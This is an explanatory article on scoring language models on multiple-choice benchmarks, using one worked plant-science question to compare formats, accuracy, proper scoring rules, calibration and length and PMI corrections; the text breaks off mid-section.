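# Scoring multiple-choice benchmarks for language models: accuracy, answer probability and other metrics compared

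## How does a language model take a multiple-choice test?

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a short list of options, one of which is correct. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have relied on these benchmarks for years, mainly because scoring them needs no human judge. A language model assigns probabilities to text, so evaluators must decide how to turn each question into text and how to turn the resulting probabilities, or the model's reply, into a score. These decisions can change the score a good deal. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) collected the published scores of one model, Meta's Llama 2 13B, on one set of science questions and found figures from 48.8% to 67.6%.

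### Tokens and log-likelihood

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it estimates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. To score existing text, the software only looks up the probability the model gave each token in it, based on the tokens before it.

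Suppose a prompt asks what plants take in from the air, and the text to score is "carbon dioxide", which makes two tokens. If the model gives "carbon" a probability of 0.055, and then gives "dioxide" 0.55 once "carbon" stands before it, the whole answer has a probability of 0.055 × 0.55, or about 0.03. Products like this become tiny for longer texts, so researchers take logarithms and add. The log-likelihood of a text *y* with *m* tokens, after a prompt *x*, is

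$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

With natural logarithms, log-likelihood is measured in nats, and the example comes to −2.9 − 0.6 = −3.5 nats. A log-likelihood is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means the text is more probable.

In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe how their widely used testing software, the LM Evaluation Harness, computes the log probability of an answer. The software joins the prompt and the answer into one sequence and runs the model over it once. One run is enough because the model produces a next-token distribution at every position simultaneously. The software then adds up the log probabilities of the answer's tokens, without the model generating any text.

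### Base and instruction-tuned models

Whether a model can usefully write an answer depends on its training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token over a very large body of text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to respond to requests. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes both stages for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The base models learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the first stage of training. The developers then used example responses, comparisons between better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning to make an Instruct version, which replies directly, and a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before the final answer.

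A base model given a question may well continue with a second question, as if it were writing an exam paper. Testers therefore tend to score base models by the probabilities they assign to the answer options, and instruction-tuned models by their replies. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in more than 100 languages, follows this rule.

### One question in four formats

Take the question "What do plants take in from the air to make sugar?" with the options carbon dioxide, oxygen, nitrogen and water vapour. Carbon dioxide is correct, and the other three are the distractors. In the cloze format the prompt contains the question alone:

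```
Question: What do plants take in from the air to make sugar?
Answer:
```

The software appends each option's full text to the prompt in turn and records its log-likelihood. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out that the order of the options cannot affect the result, since the prompt never lists them. The format came into use with GPT-3 in 2020. According to Gu and colleagues, GPT-3's developers got much better results with it than with an ordinary exam layout, which is unnatural for a pure next-token predictor. One limitation is that "none of the above" is meaningless when the prompt doesn't list the other options.

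The lettered format looks like a school test:

```
Question: What do plants take in from the air to make sugar?
 A. carbon dioxide
 B. oxygen
 C. nitrogen
 D. water vapour
Answer:
```

Here the software compares only the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, tested GPT-3 this way. Two years later the format was still rare enough for Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, to call cloze prompting near-universal and argue against it. They objected that cloze scoring confuses how likely a sentence is as English with how likely it is as an answer, and that it gives the model no chance to compare the options. It also costs more: one run of the model per option, where the lettered format needs a single run.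 (The difference is often smaller in practice. Biderman and colleagues note that an option of one token needs no run of its own, because its probability already appears in the run for any other option.)

The lettered format requires the model to connect each letter with the text beside it. Models differ in this ability, and small ones often lack it. Spaces in the prompt also matter, because most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as different tokens. Gu and colleagues put a space before every label in the list so that the listed "A" and the "A" after "Answer:" are the same token.

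A hybrid format lists the options without letters and scores their full text:

```
Question: What do plants take in from the air to make sugar?
 - carbon dioxide
 - oxygen
 - nitrogen
 - water vapour
Answer:
```

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) tested this version. Biderman and colleagues use the same word for a slightly different prompt, which keeps the letters in the list but still scores the full text. Before version 0.4.0, their software scored Hendrycks and colleagues' test this way.

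The last format is a request for a written answer:

```
Answer the question below. End your reply with the letter of the correct option.

What do plants take in from the air to make sugar?
A. carbon dioxide
B. oxygen
C. nitrogen
D. water vapour
```

The reply may be one letter or a page of reasoning. *Global PIQA* allows up to 2,048 tokens. A program then searches the reply for the chosen option, usually by looking for a pattern such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. A model that gives the right answer in an unexpected form can be marked wrong. Biderman and colleagues warn that outsiders can hardly tell a wrong answer from a badly formatted one without seeing the extraction code and the replies.

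In all four formats, testers often put a few solved questions, commonly five, before the real one. This is called few-shot prompting. The names of the formats vary. Cloze scoring is also called "completion formulation" or "ranked classification". The lettered format is also called "multiple-choice formulation" or "multiple choice prompting", and *Models Know Models Best* (2026), which compares the two formats on 22 models, calls it "symbol-based" evaluation.

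### What each format leaves on record

After a cloze run the tester holds a small table for every question. For the plant question it might look like this, with invented values in nats:

| Option | Characters | Log-likelihood after the question | Log-likelihood without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| carbon dioxide (correct) | 14 | −3.5 | −9.0 |
| oxygen | 6 | −2.8 | −7.0 |
| nitrogen | 8 | −4.0 | −7.5 |
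| water vapour | 12 | −6.0 | −9.5 |

The last column comes from a second set of runs in which the prompt is only "Answer:". Testers do these runs when they want to correct for answer wording that is common or rare regardless of the question.

The simplest marking rule takes the option with the highest log-likelihood after the question as the model's choice. Here that option is oxygen, so the rule marks the model wrong. As probabilities, the four values are about 6% for oxygen, 3% for carbon dioxide, 1.8% for nitrogen and 0.2% for water vapour. They add up to 11%, and the other 89% belongs to continuations that begin differently, such as "CO2", "sunlight" or "Plants take in". A hybrid run produces the same kind of table. A lettered run also produces four numbers, but each is for a single token, so the length and wording of the options don't directly affect them.

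Some testers score only the correct answer and leave out the distractors. For example, one variant in *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) adds up the log-likelihoods of the correct answers across the whole benchmark.

A tester can mark a written answer right, wrong or unreadable, but cannot tell from it how close the model came to choosing another answer. With the table of log probabilities, the tester can work out both the choice and how close it was, and can apply a new scoring rule later without running the model again. However, many companies that sell access to their models over the internet withhold or restrict log probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of higher-level mathematics with three options per question, therefore ranks options by log-likelihood for models with public weights and uses written answers for closed ones. That may be the best anyone can do,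 but it makes a gap of a few points between an open and a closed model hard to interpret.

### The benchmarks and their chance levels

The most familiar score is accuracy, the share of questions on which the model ranks the correct option highest or writes the correct answer. The accuracy expected from random guessing is called the chance level, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. An accuracy of 45% is therefore well above chance on a four-option test but below chance on a two-option one.

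- MMLU, the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law, many of them from practice exams (chance level 25%).
- ARC, which Clark, Cowhey and colleagues introduced in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018), has 7,787 school science questions, usually with four options (about 25%), and its Challenge set holds the 2,590 that two simple word-matching programs both got wrong.
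- HellaSwag, from Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, gives the start of an everyday scene or a how-to text and asks for the real continuation among four, the other three being machine-written endings selected to fool a classifier (25%).
- PIQA, from Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019), in *PIQA*, states a practical goal, such as making an outdoor pillow, and offers two solutions that often differ by a word or two (50%).
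- SocialIQA, from Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *SocialIQA*, describes a social situation and asks about motives, feelings or what happens next, with three options (33.3%).

Only MMLU was published with a prompt for language models. The models tested in the HellaSwag, PIQA and SocialIQA papers were first trained on thousands of the questions, with an added output layer that learned to pick an option. Clark and colleagues tested ARC on older question-answering systems. Later users had to adapt these benchmarks to prompted language models themselves, and Biderman and colleagues observe that their methods diverged because no original implementation existed to settle disputes. This seems to be a large part of why one benchmark can have so many scores.

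### Who uses the scores

Developers use multiple-choice tests during a model's development, mainly to choose training data. Training a large model on each candidate dataset would be far too expensive. Qian and colleagues write that developers usually train a small model on each dataset instead, then keep the dataset whose model scores best. Their study compares 26 models of two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that differ only in their training text. For Olmo 3, whose largest model has 32 billion parameters, Ettinger and colleagues made these decisions using experiments of at most one billion parameters and 100 billion tokens.

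Developers also use these scores to make decisions about a model's design. *Byte Language Models* (2026) compares models that read raw bytes with models that read ordinary tokens, scoring each option by its summed log-likelihood. At one billion parameters, the byte model reaches 62.8% on ARC and the token model reaches 61.4%. Gaps between small models are often about this narrow, and developers have to judge whether they are real.

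Readers of release reports instead want to know which finished model to use or build on. Ettinger and colleagues report MMLU scores of 86.4% for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, 88.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and 74.6% for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Their tables for base models mix formats, with ARC, PIQA and SocialIQA in lettered form and HellaSwag in cloze form. *OPEN-1B* (2026) follows a rule proposed by Gu and colleagues, running both formats and reporting the better result, but uses only the lettered format for its separate MMLU figure to save computing time. OLMo 2 1B, the older model it uses for comparison, scores 26.9% on that MMLU test, within two points of guessing.

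## What does each score compute from the same answer?

The cloze run on the plant question left a log-likelihood for each of the four options. Apart from the answer key and the length of the correct answer, the scores below need nothing else. Write $\ell_i$ for the log-likelihood of option *i*, *n* for the number of options and *c* for the correct one. Most of the scores start from one of two conversions:

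$$P_i = e^{\ell_i} \qquad\qquad q_i = \frac{P_i}{P_1 + P_2 + \cdots + P_n}$$

$P_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to option $i$'s text, out of everything it could write after the prompt. $q_i$ is that option's share of the listed options' total probability.

| Option | Log-likelihood | Probability $P$ | Share among the options $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| carbon dioxide (correct) | −3.5 | 0.0302 | 0.270 |
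| oxygen | −2.8 | 0.0608 | 0.544 |
| nitrogen | −4.0 | 0.0183 | 0.164 |
| water vapour | −6.0 | 0.0025 | 0.022 |
| all four | | 0.1118 | 1.000 |

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, describe multiple-choice scoring as a chain of such steps, from the log-likelihood of the correct answer to $P$, then to $q$, and finally to accuracy or the Brier score. The distractors first affect the score at the step from $P$ to $q$.

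### Scores that use only the correct answer

Answer probability is simply $P_c$, here 0.030. Bits per byte starts from the same log-likelihood, converts it from nats to bits and divides by the length of the answer's text:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\ell_c}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes}} = \frac{3.5}{0.693 \times 14} = 0.361$$

"Carbon dioxide" has 14 bytes, one for each letter and one for the space. (Software that also counts the space before the answer would get 15 bytes and a score of 0.337.) A lower score is better. The number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer, so testers can compare models that split text into different tokens.

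For one question, a higher answer probability always means fewer bits per byte. Over a whole benchmark, the two scores can rank models differently, because answer probability is averaged directly while bits per byte averages logarithms. Suppose one model gives the correct answers to two equally long questions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001, and another gives 0.3 to both. The first model has the higher average probability, 0.45 against 0.30, but its average log-likelihood is much worse, −4.66 against −1.20, because of the answer it gave a probability of 0.0001.

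### Scores that set the correct answer against the distractors

Probability among the options is $q_c$, here 0.270. The margin is the correct option's value minus the highest value among the distractors. In probability it is 0.030 − 0.061 = −0.031, negative because a distractor is more probable than the correct option. In log-likelihood it is −3.5 − (−2.8) = −0.7. If every $P_i$ were ten times smaller, the margin in probability would shrink to −0.003, while the margin in log-likelihood and the probability among the options would stay the same.

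The Brier score compares the whole set of shares with the ideal forecast, which has 1 on the correct option and 0 elsewhere. It adds up the squared differences:

$$\text{Brier} = (1 - q_c)^2 + \sum_{i \neq c} q_i^2 = 0.533 + 0.296 + 0.027 + 0.0005 = 0.856$$

A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible forecast, which puts all the probability on one wrong answer, scores 2. The log score is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability among the options, here −ln 0.270 = 1.309. It is also 0 for a perfect forecast but has no upper limit.

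A model can do better than guessing on one of these scores and worse on the other. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options gets a Brier score of 0.75 and a log score of 1.386. On the plant question, the model's Brier score is worse (0.856) but its log score is better (1.309). The log score depends only on the probability on the correct option, which is slightly above a quarter. The Brier score also depends on how the model spreads the rest, and here it puts most of the rest on oxygen. If it had split the remaining 73% evenly among the three distractors, its Brier score would have been 0.710 and its log score would have been the same.

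Papers also report the Brier score in different directions and on different scales. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) puts a minus sign in front of the score, so that higher is better. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (Goliakova, Renard and colleagues, 2025) reports 1 minus the score and treats the range as 0 to 1, although its formula can go down to −1.

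### Accuracy, and scores that need no answer key

Accuracy gives the plant question 0 points out of 1, because the model ranks oxygen first. If options tie for first place, Gneiting and Raftery's version divides the point among them, so a model that ranks all four options equally averages 25%.

Total probability is the sum of all the $P_i$, here 0.112. A tester could compute it without knowing which option is correct. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to choose training data with small models, suggests that a high total may reflect a model's exposure to the subject of the test, since the incorrect options are usually relevant words too.

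To see the differences more clearly, suppose another model gives carbon dioxide the same −3.5, but oxygen −4.5, nitrogen −5.0 and water vapour −6.0.

| Score | Uses | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | correct answer alone | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Bits per byte (lower is better) | correct answer alone | 0.361 | 0.361 |
| Probability among the options | correct answer and distractors | 0.270 | 0.598 |
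| Margin in probability | correct answer and best distractor | −0.031 | 0.019 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | correct answer and distractors | 0.856 | 0.230 |
| Log score (lower is better) | correct answer and distractors | 1.309 | 0.515 |
| Accuracy | which option came first | 0 | 1 |
| Total probability | all options, no answer key | 0.112 | 0.051 |

The second model has learned that oxygen and nitrogen are poor answers. Answer probability and bits per byte don't change, because the probability of carbon dioxide is the same in both models. Total probability falls by more than half, so a tester who read it as a measure of knowledge would prefer the first model. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability, also fails to reflect the improvement. Goliakova and colleagues include it among their metrics, scaled so that an even spread scores 1. Calculated from the shares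 $q$, it is 0.769 for the first model and 0.763 for the second, although only the second favours the right answer.

### Names for the same scores

Magnusson and colleagues and Qian and colleagues define several of the same scores under different names.

| Score | Magnusson and colleagues | Qian and colleagues | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | CORRECT PROB | AnsProb | probability over the vocabulary (Schaeffer and colleagues) |
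| Probability among the options | NORM CORRECT PROB | CondProb | probability over the choices (Schaeffer and colleagues) |
| Margin | MARGIN | | |
| Total probability | TOTAL PROB | | |
| Accuracy from raw log-likelihoods | ACCURACY | Acc | acc (LM Evaluation Harness) |
| Accuracy after length normalisation | ACCURACY, per character or per token | Acc, character-normalised | acc_norm (LM Evaluation Harness) |
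| Brier score | | | quadratic score (Gneiting and Raftery) |

Scores with the same name can differ between papers. Magnusson and colleagues normalise by character length unless they specify otherwise, so their CORRECT PROB for the plant question would not be 0.030. Qian and colleagues note that AnsProb and CondProb are true probabilities of the model only when the log-likelihoods are uncorrected. After PMI correction, which subtracts the log-likelihood an option has without the question, AnsProb can exceed 1.

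"Negative log-likelihood" is also ambiguous. Schaeffer and colleagues use it to mean $-\ell_c$, which is 3.5 here. When it appears beside the Brier score as a measure of a model's forecast over the answer options, as in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), it normally means the log score, which is 1.309 here.

### Which scores favour honest probabilities?

Statisticians have long studied how to score forecasts, often for the weather. A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast based on the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery call a rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast gives a worse expected score. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper.

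Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of two-option questions. Option A is correct for 70% of them and option B for 30%, perhaps because the answer depends on a subtle condition that the model overlooks. Fan (2026) uses a case like this in *Beyond Sharpening*, a paper on training models to reason, to ask what a model should learn. The honest forecast gives A a probability of 0.7 on every question. The table gives the average score for that forecast and three others.

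| Probability on A | Average probability on the correct option | Accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.765 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | infinite |

Both strictly proper scores are best at 0.7. For the Brier score the algebra is short. If A is correct with frequency *b* and the model puts *r* on A, the expected score is

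$$2b(1-r)^2 + 2(1-b)r^2 = 2(r-b)^2 + 2b(1-b)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when *r* equals *b*.

The average probability on the correct option is $br + (1-b)(1-r)$. This is a straight line in the forecast *r*, so its highest point is at one end, and the best forecast is always 0 or 1, however uncertain the model ought to be. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) show this for two outcomes in *Properization*. They also show that if every forecaster replaces an honest forecast with the 0 or 1 that earns the best expected score, the average probability becomes accuracy.

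Exaggeration neither helps nor hurts accuracy. In the table, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 all reach 70%. By Gneiting and Raftery's definitions, accuracy is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states that it is not proper, a claim Brehmer and Gneiting reject. The guide's practical point still holds, because accuracy gives a forecaster no reason to report the right probability as long as the right option has the highest one.

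The Brier and log scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. The guide gives the example of a 0.99 forecast for something that doesn't happen. The squared error is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while the log loss is 4.6 and would keep growing as the forecast approached certainty. A few such mistakes can dominate a benchmark's average log score.

It is fair to ask why any of this matters for a language model, which isn't trying to win at a benchmark. One reason is selection. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest average probability among the options will prefer an overconfident checkpoint to an honest one with the same knowledge, by 0.70 to 0.58 in the example above. Training is another. Fan studies reinforcement learning that maximises the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and splits that chance into two parts:

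$$q_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \text{Brier}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i^2$$

For the plant question, this is 0.270 = 0.072 + 0.198. The second term is half the probability that two sampled answers agree, whether or not they are right. It grows whenever the model concentrates its probability on any single answer, including oxygen.

Fan trained a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters with a common method called GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with written answers. After 150 training steps, the chance that a single sample was correct rose from 0.388 to 0.514. When Fan took 16 samples per problem and used the most frequent answer, accuracy fell from 0.680 to 0.668. In this experiment, at least, most of the gain came from the model giving the answers it already preferred more often.

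### Expected accuracy

The average of $q_c$ is improper but still useful, because it shows how often the model would be right, on average, if software drew each answer at random using the model's own probabilities for the options. For the plant question, that is 27% of the time. Bean, Korgul and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?*, call this expected accuracy. They report it because chatbots usually sample their replies instead of always taking the most probable token.

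Their test had 874 five-option questions from Polish medical licensing exams, in lettered format, and they restricted the open models to the five letters. The models are old now, but the results show how far the two figures can drift apart:

| Model | Accuracy | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 74.6% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.3% | 63.7% |
| Med42 70B | 72.3% | 72.1% |
| Phi 3 Medium | 67.6% | 66.1% |

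The two Llama models have nearly the same accuracy, but their expected accuracy differs by ten points because Llama 3.1 left much more probability on other letters. That difference matters to someone who samples answers instead of always taking the top letter.

In the cloze format, free sampling would produce the exact words "carbon dioxide" only 3% of the time. Some of the other replies, such as "CO2", would also be right, but neither $P_c$ nor $q_c$ counts them because they are not among the listed options.

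### Confidence calibration

A model has good confidence calibration if its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. It gives oxygen about 54% here, and about 54% of all the answers it gives that level of confidence should be correct. A single wrong answer is weak evidence of poor calibration, so testers need many questions to measure it.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Testers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

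$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{N_k}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_k - \text{confidence}_k\,\bigr|$$

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for methods that estimate a model's uncertainty, uses 15 bins. This version checks only the top option, so *CORAL* adds a class-wise version that covers every option.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can bring calibration error close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. For example, suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right. The first gives 60% confidence for every answer. The second gives 90% for half its answers, of which 45 of 50 are right, and 30% for the rest, of which 15 of 50 are right. Both have a calibration error of zero, but only the second model's confidence helps a user decide which answers to trust. The average squared gap between confidence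 and outcome reflects this difference, since it is 0.24 for the first model and 0.15 for the second.

That squared gap is also called a Brier score, but it compares one confidence figure with right or wrong, whereas the version above compares a full set of shares with the answer key. For the plant question, the one-figure version gives 0.544² = 0.296 and the full version gives 0.856. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which asks models to write an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, uses the one-figure version, so its baseline for honest guessing among four options is 0.1875 rather than the full version's 0.75. The two imaginary models are equally well calibrated but score differently, so *ConfidenceBench* is only partly right to describe lower values as better calibration.

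School exams offer another way to score written confidence. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried several such schemes on 31 models. In one, the model picks a confidence level along with its answer:

| Level | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 2 | −2 |
| High | 3 | −6 |

If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected points are *p* at the low level, 4*p* − 2 at the medium level and 9*p* − 6 at the high level. The medium level becomes the best choice when *p* passes two thirds, and the high level when it passes 0.8, so the scheme works as a coarse proper scoring rule. It ranked the models in much the same order as plain accuracy did. Having the models instead write out a probability for each option, and applying the full Brier score, moved the rankings further from the accuracy ranking than rewording the prompt did.

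Bias calibration adjusts option scores to cancel a preference that the model has independent of the question, such as for the letter A. Despite the shared name, it is separate from confidence calibration, which concerns how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model can prefer A even when its confidence is well matched on average, or be badly overconfident without preferring any letter.

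### Correcting accuracy for chance

Chance-corrected accuracy puts tests with different numbers of options on one scale, where 0 is the chance level and 1 is a perfect score:

$$\text{corrected accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance level}}{1 - \text{chance level}}$$

Corrected for guessing, an accuracy of 45% becomes (0.45 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.27 with four options and (0.45 − 0.50) / 0.50 = −0.10 with two. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) needed this correction in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, where they trained models to recognise text from a copy of themselves running at a given numerical precision. Accuracy reached about 61% when the model chose between two texts and about 60% when it chose among three, which become 0.22 and 0.40 after correction.

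*STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, makes the same correction through a marking rule. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1/(*n* − 1), so with four options, a model that guesses at random gains 1 point a quarter of the time, loses a third of a point otherwise, and averages zero. *STEER-ME* calls the result "normalized accuracy", but it is unrelated to acc_norm, which adjusts for the length of the options. *Check The Scoreboard* includes a scheme with the same penalty that also lets the model decline to answer for 0 points. A model can then score higher by declining questions it would get wrong, so the test also measures how well it identifies them.

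On a single benchmark where every question has the same number of options, the correction can't change the ranking of models, because it rescales every score in the same way. It matters when a tester averages over benchmarks with different chance levels. Qian and colleagues also set negative results to zero before averaging. This stops one bad task from dragging down the average, but it slightly inflates the scores of weak models. A model that only guesses will land above chance on some tasks and below it on others, and setting the negative results to zero stops them from cancelling out the positive ones.

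The same rescaling works for other scores. Gneiting and Raftery give the general form, which forecasters call a skill score. It divides the gain over a reference forecast by the gain that a perfect forecast would make. With an even spread over four options as the reference, the skill scores for the plant question are 0.03 for probability among the options, 0.06 for the log score and −0.14 for the Brier score. Gneiting and Raftery caution that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Their concern applies where the reference forecast's score depends on the outcomes, as it can in weather forecasting. An even spread over four options gets a Brier score of 0.75 whichever option is correct, so the honest forecast is still the best one after rescaling.

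## How are scores corrected for long answers and common wording?

On the plant question, the rule that picks the highest log-likelihood chose oxygen (−2.8 nats) over carbon dioxide (−3.5). Length is part of the reason, because an extra token nearly always lowers a summed log-likelihood and can never raise it. An answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, scores −3.6 nats, slightly worse than a one-token answer with a probability of 0.03, which scores −3.5. Biderman and colleagues warn that raw scoring may often pick the shortest option.

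An option's summed log-likelihood measures how likely the model is to write that exact string, but the test is about which option is correct. A long, specific string is less likely to appear than a short one, so a lower sum for the long string is accurate even when it is the correct answer. The two main corrections are to divide the option's log-likelihood by its length, or to subtract the log-likelihood it has without the question.

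The table shows both corrections applied to the plant question, assuming that "oxygen" and "nitrogen" are one token each and "water vapour" is two. The last row gives the correct option's share after each column is converted into shares, as in the earlier formula for $q$.

| Option | Raw sum | Per token | Per character | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carbon dioxide (correct) | −3.5 | −1.75 | −0.250 | 5.5 |
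| oxygen | −2.8 | −2.80 | −0.467 | 4.2 |
| nitrogen | −4.0 | −4.00 | −0.500 | 3.5 |
| water vapour | −6.0 | −3.00 | −0.500 | 3.5 |
| Share of the correct option | 0.270 | 0.574 | 0.297 | 0.648 |

All three corrections put carbon dioxide first, so the model now gets the question right. Its probabilities haven't changed at all.

### Tokens, characters and bytes

Dividing by the number of tokens gives the average log probability per token. GPT-3's developers did this for most of their tests, according to a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind the LM Evaluation Harness. EleutherAI objects that the result depends on the tokenizer. If a second model gives every string the same probability as the first, but its tokenizer splits "oxygen" into three tokens instead of one, oxygen's score per token rises from −2.8 to −0.93, making it the top-scoring answer again. The two models then get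 different marks even though they assign the same probabilities.

Gu and colleagues consider this objection irrelevant because the division only has to rank the options within one model, and that model's tokenizer stays the same. That is true of a single model, but the oxygen example shows that the tokenizer can still determine which option scores highest, so it can also affect a comparison between two models. The effect seems small in practice. When Gu and colleagues ran 15 base models on nine benchmarks with both versions, average accuracy never differed by more than 2.3 points.

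Dividing by characters or bytes avoids the problem, and in plain English text the two give the same result. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an accented or Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and most Chinese characters take three. If all the options of a question use one script, switching from characters to bytes divides every score by roughly the same factor and rarely changes which option scores highest. It does change the size of the scores, which matters when comparing them across languages.

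Gu and colleagues count the space before the answer as part of the option's length, which helps short options a little. Oxygen's score rises from −0.467 to −0.400, while carbon dioxide's rises only from −0.250 to −0.233. The tie between nitrogen and water vapour also disappears.

*Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) compares several of these scores. It applies length correction only to options scored as full text, because the correction can't change the result in the lettered format.

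### Why per-character probabilities sit near chance

The correct option ranks first in the per-character column, but its share is only 0.297, barely above the chance level of 0.25. Dividing by length shrinks the gaps between options as well as the scores. Carbon dioxide leads oxygen by 0.217 nats per character, so their shares are nearly equal.

Even a very confident model can't get far from chance on this score. Take a question with four options, where the model gives the correct one a probability close to 1 and each ten-character distractor a probability of $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. The correct option's share is above 0.999 from the raw values. Per character, the scores are about 0 and −1, and the share is

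$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{0} + 3e^{-1}} = 0.475$$

This is why published per-character probabilities among the options tend to be just above chance, even for models with much higher accuracy. A score of 0.30 therefore doesn't mean that the model is nearly guessing.

Answer probability moves the other way, rising for carbon dioxide from 0.030 to $e^{-0.25}$, or 0.779. The new value is the geometric mean probability per character, which for plain English text converts directly to bits per byte.

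### Does dividing by length go too far?

In the plant example, "dioxide" was easy to predict after "carbon", which raised the average. Similarly, in longer texts the first few tokens are hard to predict and later ones become easier as the context grows, so an average per token tends to favour long options.

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) found that on HellaSwag the summed log-likelihood fell with answer length, as expected, but the average per token rose with it, and the average per byte was also correlated with length. The small model Llama 3.2 1B got 72% of questions right when the correct ending was the longest and 59% when it was not. The paper concludes that models implicitly prefer longer answers. Part of the gap may have another cause, because HellaSwag's wrong endings are machine-written and questions with a long human-written ending could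 be easier. Still, the correlations suggest that length-corrected scores may remain biased by length.

In other cases, the division doesn't help. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, reports that accuracy after byte division was unexpectedly lower than raw accuracy for most models on a task whose answers differed only slightly in length. With so little length bias to remove, the division may mostly have changed which answer ranked first when scores were close. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of fine-tuned small models, found that division by characters often beat division by tokens on HellaSwag and PIQA, but models trained to write the answer's label often did better with division by tokens.

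### Surface form competition

A correct option can also have a low probability because the model gives probability to other wordings of the same idea. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) names this effect and illustrates it with a question from CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge. The question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options include "whirlpool bath", "puddle" and "cup". A model may well put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is the right idea but isn't an option. Since the probabilities of all strings sum to 1, this leaves less for "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" can score higher. On the plant question, "CO2" competes with "carbon dioxide" in the same way.

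Their remedy is the PMI correction, which compares the option's log-likelihood after the question with its log-likelihood after a short neutral prompt $x_0$:

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x_0)$$

For carbon dioxide this is −3.5 − (−9.0) = 5.5, so the question makes the phrase $e^{5.5}$, or about 245, times as likely. Oxygen becomes 67 times as likely, and the other two about 33 times. An unusual phrase like "whirlpool bath" has a very low probability even before the question is added, so the corrected score no longer penalises it for being unusual.

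Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of an option's probability with no context varied wildly, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not learned to predict short excerpts on their own. They therefore used a neutral prompt of a few words that suggest the type of text to come, such as "because" for questions about causes. In the plant example, the neutral prompt is "Answer:".

There is a neat mathematical argument for the correction. By Bayes' rule, PMI is the same in both directions:

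$$\log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \log \frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)}$$

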